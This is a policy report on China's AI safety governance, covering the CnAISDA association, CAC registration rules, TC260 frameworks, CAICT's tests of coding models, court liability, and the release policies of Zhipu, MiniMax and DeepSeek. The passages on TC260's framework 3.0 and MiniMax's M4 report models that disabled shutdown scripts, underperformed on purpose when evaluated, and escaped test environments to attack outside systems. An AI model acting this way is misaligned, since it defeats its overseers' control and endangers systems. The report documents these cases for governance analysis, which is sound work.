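CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up since 2023. Its eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
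- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the association, drawing on dozens of interviews. It reports that several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute. A network let the government support all the main institutions without choosing between them.

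CnAISDA also cost very little. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Elmgren and colleagues found CnAISDA's position unchanged in October 2025. Its members test models, but they already did so before they joined.

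The association has some official standing, but Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how it relates to the government or which department backs it. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became its main public advocate, said that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, was the first official to confirm this publicly, at the session where the revised commitments appeared. The association has no known power to inspect a developer, demand test results or delay a release.

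### Chinese developers or foreign governments?

CnAISDA seems to have been set up mainly to talk to foreigners. It launched in Paris, and in 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to emphasise safety abroad and development at home.

The English and Chinese texts of the revised commitments differ in a similar way. The English text describes promises of self-discipline as a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese text mentions only the trust of society. In its announcement, CAICT also said that foreign participants at the conference highly praised China's work on voluntary commitments, but it offered no evidence there that the work had made models safer.

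The commitments differ even more clearly from the founding document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. That document calls for scientific agreement on red lines, "early warning thresholds" to flag any AI system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival, and a way for the international community to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The commitments that CnAISDA launched for Chinese companies five months later contain no red lines, thresholds or means of curbing a model.

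Its position on open weights is consistent with this. In an article about the launch, Fu Ying conceded that open models may be more vulnerable to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was replying to Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Her argument also defended the way many leading Chinese developers distribute their models.

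There is evidence that the people involved mean what they say. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of CnAISDA's leading figures, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member, published its own risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, including red lines for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Singer and colleagues also see signs that this group may be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 a Politburo study session called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. But Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the government's first priority at home.

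The two conveners thus seem to have had different audiences. CAICT, working through the AIIA, gathered Chinese companies' signatures, set a date for their replies and published what they sent. CnAISDA presented the results to foreign experts and governments. The additions made under its name in 2025 fit that role, since one concerns international cooperation and the other alludes to a risk that foreign safety institutes care about. CnAISDA was still convening in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion of frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the Shanghai conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

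### The alliance's work in 2026

The AIIA held its annual plenary in Beijing on 3 February 2026. Gan Xiaobin, an industry ministry official, asked for stronger industry self-regulation in a speech mostly about manufacturing, chips and industrial AI models. Yu Xiaohui listed five priorities for the year: a national testing platform, more industrial uses of AI, closer links between chip and model developers, support for companies expanding abroad and, last, stronger self-discipline.

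SESEC did not list the safety commitments among the meeting's results. The alliance presented six pieces of research, including a new version of its safety benchmark and a report on AI security practices in industry. It also announced a joint initiative on environmentally sustainable AI. SESEC mentioned no second round of disclosures, no new signatories and no tests of the 2025 disclosures. The alliance had 1,439 member organisations by then, so even if every signatory was a member, fewer than 2% had signed.

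CAICT has also worked on voluntary promises about AI agents. Its general pact on agents, made with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others, is stricter than the safety commitments in one respect, because signatories promise to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally. This is a stopping condition of sorts, but it applies to a product already in use, not to the decision to release a model.

The commitments could still lead to binding rules. In 2019 and 2020, the AIIA's working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and the self-discipline pledge, which Singer argues formed a basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, the safety commitments are preparing the way for law rather than helping companies avoid it. But those earlier rules dealt with what people see online, where the government already had firm views. Rules on catastrophic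 risk have been slower to follow. In June 2026, eighteen months after the first companies signed, Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

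## China's binding AI rules and state-run model testing

Chinese AI developers are subject to binding rules whether or not they signed the AI Safety Commitments. The rules cover forbidden content, personal data and the protection of minors in detail, but they do not require developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. For those dangers, China has official guidance that carries no penalties, voluntary testing at a state institute, and the companies' own promises.

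### How a public chatbot gets approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator) and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to register its service and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. Zhang and colleagues summarise Article 4 as requiring the provider to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

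The process usually has four steps:

1. The company tests its own model and submits a file to the CAC's provincial office, including a safety assessment, an account of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. The provincial office checks the file and tries out the model.
3. The national CAC reviews the application and, if satisfied, issues a registration number.
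4. The company displays the number in its product, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model follows a lighter procedure with the local office.

The assessment uses a national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so departing from it does not in itself break the law. But the standard is nearly compulsory for companies that need to register. Zhang and colleagues explain that it turns the general aims of the Interim Measures into concrete assessment criteria, and a company that ignores those criteria risks being refused registration.

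The standard covers 31 categories of risk. The technical document that preceded it in 2024 had the same number, in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age.
- Five concern commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets.
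- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical advice.

The 2024 document also set pass marks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and could refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

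### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures set no fines. The April 2023 draft would have fined violators between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but the final text relies on the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty for a violation, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. For a company the size of Alibaba, losing its chatbot would do far more harm than a fine of that amount.

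By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, up from 64 a year earlier. It also removes products already on the market. It said that from April to June 2025, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents and about 3,700 accounts, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content. No Chinese voluntary code has produced comparable results, though these totals don't show how many cases involved a major developer, and many of the targets were small tools for tasks such as face-swapping.

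### Where the binding rules stop

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model, use it internally or test it for months without registering it.

The 31 categories also have little to do with dangerous capabilities. An assessor could treat instructions for making a pathogen as illegal content, and some test questions probably cover such requests. But each question tests only whether the model refuses that request, while a safety framework is supposed to measure how much the model could help a determined user who gets around the refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current rules mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophic risks.

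The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly explains in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the ChinAI newsletter by George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, discusses the interview.

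| Subject | Binding rules | Guidance and promises |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Assessment before public launch; duty to stop and remove illegal output | Detailed criteria in GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Personal data | Personal Information Protection Law, with large fines | Industry pact on AI agents |
| Minors | Duty to prevent over-reliance and addiction; separate rules on minors online | Official guidance |
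| Help with cyberattacks | Attacks are crimes, but developers need not measure a model's ability to assist them | TC260 framework; voluntary tests of coding models |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Weapons laws apply to users, but developers need not test for the capability | TC260 framework; a vague clause on misuse in the 2025 commitments |
| Loss of human control | No specific duty to test | TC260 framework; May 2026 policy on agents |

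The AI Safety Commitments do little to fill the gap on weapons and loss of control, because neither version mentions weapons or sets a limit.

### TC260's guidance on catastrophic risk

China's official guidance on these dangers comes from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, which has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. It also covered the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

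Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the drafting, and one of its technical centres took part along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The text therefore reflects the regulator's views.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific than its predecessors about how control could fail. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of test environments and into real outside systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that humans may be unable to foresee or control the pace and direction of progress. The framework also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

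But on catastrophic risk, the framework's stated aim is only to "actively study" norms that could win consensus. The same paragraph gives development and safety equal weight, then makes promoting innovation the "first priority". One of the listed safety risks is that certain countries use export controls to cut off chips and software. Such controls are a real problem for Chinese developers, but they concern China's economic position more than model safety.

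TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, finalized in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues call them China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI, but also want developers to maintain safety frameworks, a form of prevention they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

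Other official statements in 2026 were also stronger than the rules. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should always remain under human control. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI's use in biology. Under the joint policy on AI agents from May, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, but policy opinions of this kind carry no fines.

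CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said there was an urgent need to fill gaps in regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. An official from a research academy that helped write the framework described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators spot-check them. This system could provide the outside checks that voluntary commitments lack, if it is extended to dangerous capabilities.

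### CAICT's tests of coding models

The most informative state-run tests so far come from CAICT, which also drafted the AI Safety Commitments. In 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as generating malware.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
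| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The detailed results are more worrying than the ratings. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, non-experts who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without modification. When testers used advanced techniques to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time, and they resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. The typical rating of "medium" is hard to explain unless CAICT thought that the code was mostly too simple to cause much damage.

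Companies volunteer for the tests. CAICT announces a round and invites them to register their models. In 2026 the testing period was June and July, after which CAICT was to issue certificates and publicise results. The tests covered models, development platforms, applications, AI tools for security work, and infrastructure. CAICT recruits companies with the AI Industry Alliance, and the same two bodies gathered signatures for the commitments.

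Most of the published results are anonymous, as ChinAI notes. The tally above doesn't show which companies made the two high-risk models, so a business choosing a coding assistant can't avoid them, a journalist can't ask their developer what it fixed, and nobody can check whether a signatory of the Safety Commitments released a model after a bad result. Developers can use a certificate in advertising, so the public is likely to hear more about the models that did well.

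Anonymity also makes companies more willing to submit weak models. CAICT knows the names, and its ministry can press a developer in private. Outside researchers can run their own tests on all 15 models because the weights are open, but they can't test unreleased models, where an official tester's access would be most useful.

The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, while its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* described the scope as shrinking. Ding later withdrew that judgement because he had missed the detailed coding tests. But the November 2025 report with the full coding results did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even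 though CAICT's president had warned about them in July.

According to the same report, CAICT sets priorities by weighing a harm's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over a very advanced system gets medium-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. This is a reasonable way to allocate a small budget, but it can undervalue unlikely disasters. A 1% chance of losing a million lives is, on average, as bad as the certain loss of 10,000. CAICT's estimate of likelihood also soon looked outdated. Less than a year later, TC260 was citing reports of models that had broken out of their test environments.

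### The missing AI law and the new export controls

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Legal scholars have written model laws, and Concordia AI reported on expert drafts again in October, but none of these drafts is legally binding.

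Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the drafting groups, has made the most far-reaching proposal. Zhou wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology that poses an extreme risk, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The Safety Commitments include no comparable promise by companies to suspend their own work. But AI Safety in China reports that Zhou concedes Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

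Export controls have moved faster. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export control list. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the 40 and would need permission to export the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

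The controls would also cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology. They would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which let foreign customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. Technology already public would be exempt, and companies exporting open-source technology would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering some transfers at once, while the public could comment on the rest until 15 November.

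The commerce ministry gave safety as one reason, citing systems that could autonomously write and modify malicious software. But the exemptions fit that reason poorly, because a foreign criminal could still use a dangerous model through a programming interface, and anyone in China could use it too. The controls would do more to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands than to prevent such misuse. However, if a developer needs even a simplified licence before it publishes new weights containing restricted technology, officials could examine the model while it can still be withheld. The proposal as reported does not specify what they would look for.

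### Could a promise become a standard of care?

A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force through the courts. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI. The court (2026) describes the opinion as its first set of rules on AI cases and says it applies existing statutes because China has no dedicated AI law.

Article 3 sets the general rule. Unless a statute provides otherwise, an AI company is liable only if it was at fault. So it is not enough for a person to show that a chatbot harmed them. They must also show that the provider was careless, and that the carelessness led to the harm. Sun Haoliang (2026), a legal scholar writing in Legal Daily, lists the factors that determine how much care a developer, provider or user owes:

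- the setting in which people use the system
- how autonomous it is
- how transparent the technology and information about it are
- the potential risks and how many people they could affect
- whether it was technically possible to prevent the harm

Official commentary on the opinion adds that the more autonomous an AI system is, the greater the duty of its developers and providers relative to users (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Physical products such as self-driving cars fall under stricter product liability.

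Published accounts of the opinion do not mention voluntary pledges, but a pledge could be relevant to several of these factors. Suppose a company promised to red-team its models before every update, then released one update without testing it, and that update helped a fraudster empty someone's bank account. The promise would be good evidence that the company knew about the risk and considered the precaution feasible. If most leading developers had made the same promise, the victim could argue that red-teaming was ordinary care in the industry. The victim would still have to prove that red-teaming would have caught the problem.

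A judge would have reasons to give the pledge little weight. Its commitments are too vague to separate careful from careless conduct, and GB/T 45654-2025 is far more precise. Treating pledges as the legal standard could also penalize companies that made them more than companies that promised nothing. Courts would most likely treat a specific promise as one piece of evidence about fault. A published safety framework with named tests and thresholds would be much more useful to a claimant than the commitments.

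A pledge may also help the defendant, because a company that has documented its red-teaming can argue that it took reasonable care, even if its tests were narrow. Open-source developers get particularly lenient treatment under the opinion. According to People's Court Daily (2026), the court's newspaper, judges are to consider these developers' safety measures and disclosures, and someone who provides free open-source code modules and has publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks may not be liable at all. Disclosure under a voluntary commitment could therefore reduce a company's legal exposure without making its model any safer.

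The court's judges had divided sympathies, or at least tried to satisfy both sides. People's Court Daily reported that the committee that reviewed the draft wanted to curb AI companies' "impulse for profit" and make them take more responsibility for safety. But in the opinion, the court also tells judges to avoid imposing so much liability that they discourage a young industry from innovating, according to People's Daily (2026).

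### Did the promises delay stronger rules?

The voluntary commitments can't have caused the Interim Measures to leave out weapons and loss of control. The measures already omitted both in August 2023, nine months before Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments and sixteen months before the first companies signed the Chinese ones. The commitments could have helped the omission persist if officials thought that companies were already dealing with these risks. But no official or company has publicly cited them as a reason to wait, whereas the Bank of Russia at least mentioned its code's success when it stayed with soft regulation.

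Economic growth is a better-documented motive. It appears in TC260's "first priority" and in the Supreme People's Court's reasons for the fault rule. The CAC's changes to the 2023 draft, which removed the specific fines and exempted research, suggest the same motive. They also came before the commitments.

Competition with the United States has made Chinese officials take some AI risks more seriously. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. But AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own versions. A binding rule against developing or releasing systems with strong cyberattack abilities would hinder them, and the government may want those abilities for itself.

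If any voluntary measure has replaced law, it is more likely to be the state's guidance than the companies' promises. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC did not rush to issue new binding law after the generative AI rules, and instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. The guidance lets the regulator show that it takes catastrophic risk seriously without deciding when a company must stop. It may also be a precursor to law, since a TC260 standard on dangerous capabilities would gain force as soon as the CAC used it in registration, much as GB/T 45654-2025 has.

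The commitments have not stopped the government from regulating where it wanted control. While they were in place, it adopted the binding rules on humanlike AI services and proposed export controls that would apply to both signatories and non-signatories.

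## What Chinese developers did after signing

Chinese developers have given outsiders little evidence that they keep their safety promises. They rarely publish test results for particular models, and the three that signed the Seoul Commitments are not known to have produced the safety frameworks they promised. The best evidence of restraint comes from the second half of 2026, when Zhipu delayed publishing one model's weights, MiniMax withheld some abilities of one of its models, and DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its models.

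### Safety results for 31 models out of 857

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, searched for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Only nine models (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no model-specific results.

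The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad. All except Moonshot and StepFun signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, with ByteDance signing through its cloud business.

The count covers only what companies published, and they could have run other tests privately. Any public chatbot in China needs a safety assessment to register, so developers certainly tested some of the 813 models, though mainly for forbidden content. The Chinese commitments also don't strictly require anyone to publish test results. Signatories promised to disclose their safety measures and each model's limitations and risks, which a company could do in general terms. The count is therefore a good measure of openness but not of testing. It also makes companies that release many variants look worse. The 813 models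 average about 95 per developer and almost certainly include small versions that nobody would expect to have their own safety report.

The reported totals do not separate models released before December 2024 from later ones, so they cannot show whether signing changed anything. If all 31 results belonged to models released after the signing, and those models made up only a third of the 857, about 11% of them would have a published result. This is a rough upper estimate, since both assumptions favor the companies.

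Late results are a particular problem for open-weight models, because a company cannot recall the weights once it has released them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

Chinese developers may stay silent about risks partly because they are close to the state. Experts cited by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, say that Chinese authorities watch closely for threats from AI, so companies keep risk information to themselves to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, head of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published risk reports also help them raise money. A Chinese developer that says its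 model can help hackers gives its licensing authority a reason to intervene. The state's power over companies could therefore lead them to publish less even as they test more.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

When they joined the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI each made a more specific promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu signed in May 2024, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined only in the month of the summit, which left them almost no time.

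In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, none of them Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published one since. By early December 2026 Zhipu was almost 22 months late. The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, which makes it much easier to judge than a promise to test carefully. The Chinese signatories have failed to keep it and have faced no known penalty.

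One explanation is that no Chinese authority requires such a document. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, spoke to developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. A company with that attitude would work on the tests it needs for registration and neglect a framework that only foreign governments had asked for.

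### The Shanghai framework and Concordia's monitor

A Chinese safety framework with a stopping rule exists, but the companies that signed at Seoul did not write it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued a second version. The July 2025 version sets two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, which marks intolerable risk, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

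The laboratory used this approach to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, though many crossed a yellow one for persuasion. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the roughly 100-page assessment as thorough and its findings as similar to those of Western labs. The framework was thus usable in practice more than a year before any large Chinese developer is known to have publicly drawn on it.

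The Shanghai laboratory cannot impose the framework on anyone. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society report, considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models, partly because it trains its own. Training them also makes it a competitor of the companies whose models it might evaluate. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.

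Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models independently of their developers. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests. The rise is still compatible with the earlier finding about safeguards, because overall risk can increase even as safeguards improve if models' capabilities grow faster.

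### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu's models showed how quickly those capabilities were growing. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but this matters less than for a hosted model because anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can get around the safeguards.

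In August 2026, however, Zhipu held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then released them under a permissive licence. It also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

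The delay is evidence of restraint because Zhipu had reason to hurry. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a newsletter on open models, describes GLM-5.3 as a small model that matched the leading public American ones, a lead that a competitor could erase within weeks. The two-week delay also gives defenders a chance to find and fix some flaws before attackers get the same tool.

It is less clear what result would have stopped the release. Under the Seoul procedure, Zhipu should have set a threshold in advance and explained it, so that outsiders could compare the partners' findings with it. Without a published framework, outsiders know only that Zhipu tested the model and then released it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI sells competing models, so it gains if rivals stop releasing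 their weights, but his objection applies to any such model once the waiting period ends.

### MiniMax restricts M4

MiniMax launched M4 in early December 2026. The model has 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version. The company said it would provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions".

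The company's own tests explain the caution. MiniMax says that M4 did the following:

- It broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that people already use.
- It combined several vulnerabilities to escape its test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its internal defences.

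This is one of the most detailed public admissions of dangerous capability by any Chinese developer, even though MiniMax never published its Seoul framework. The restriction also goes further than Zhipu's delay, since ordinary users are not due to get the restricted capabilities later. It will last only if users cannot undo it, and further training can often restore abilities that a developer has suppressed. The restriction is therefore much safer on MiniMax's servers than in weights that anyone can download.

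Limiting access to "domestic" institutions suggests a motive besides safety, since a trusted foreign university could otherwise qualify as well as a Chinese one. MiniMax may simply find Chinese institutions easier to vet, but sending such capabilities abroad could also conflict with the export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October. Either way, the restriction suits the government because it keeps some of the most useful hacking tools under Chinese control.

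Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that was promoting the companies' restraint. The article also criticises Anthropic's chief executive for arguing that American companies should not pause AI development unless China does too. Global Times reliably shows how officials want foreigners to see the restrictions, but it provides no independent evidence of M4's abilities or of what MiniMax removed.

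### What DeepSeek promised in December 2026

Until then, DeepSeek had disclosed less than Zhipu or MiniMax. DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and date are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. Transformer criticised DeepSeek for not making clear whether it had safety-tested its late-2025 model, V3.2, but considered the model unlikely to be dangerous.

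On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk that general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. It covers four risks, which Liu Xiaojie (2026), a reporter for the business news outlet Yicai, sets out along with the policy's reasoning:

- **Cyberattacks**, which AI can make easier for people with little skill.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as help with designing or developing a weapon.
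- **Harmful manipulation**, in which AI uses persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes models that copy or improve themselves.

DeepSeek distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but not do so unprompted. The company therefore plans to test capabilities and tendencies separately, and then to test whether its safeguards work, according to Phoenix Tech (2026), a Chinese technology news site.

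The policy also requires separate approval to publish a model's weights, even if the model is already approved for DeepSeek's website or programming interface. This is because the filters on the company's servers do not apply to downloaded copies. Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without those filters. This addresses the weakness that CAISI pointed out in open-weight safeguards, and the Chinese commitments require nothing similar.

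### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the resulting tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
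|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled models | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin, plus approval by the committee |

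The safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and the red line, the level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability. DeepSeek has thus adopted, at least for releases, the kind of stopping condition that the Chinese commitments lack.

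TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assigns a tier to each risk area, not to the model as a whole. This is sensible because a model that is weaker than its rivals overall could still be better at finding security flaws.

The comparison with existing models is more debatable. The reasoning is that publishing a weaker model adds little danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. But the standard can weaken as the industry advances. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 for hacking ability and the leading controlled model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes weights that score 75, the same DeepSeek model falls to L1 and needs only the standard assessment, even though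 it is no less dangerous than before.

If several companies adopted this rule, the first to publish a dangerous model would loosen the conditions for the others. A cautious company could also gain by waiting for a reckless one to publish first. As written, the Seoul Commitments avoid this problem because their thresholds define intolerable risk regardless of how capable other models are. DeepSeek's red lines could also avoid it, but the policy requires the analysis only for L2 and L3.

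### Who decides

A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy and must approve any release of weights in L2 or L3. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary.

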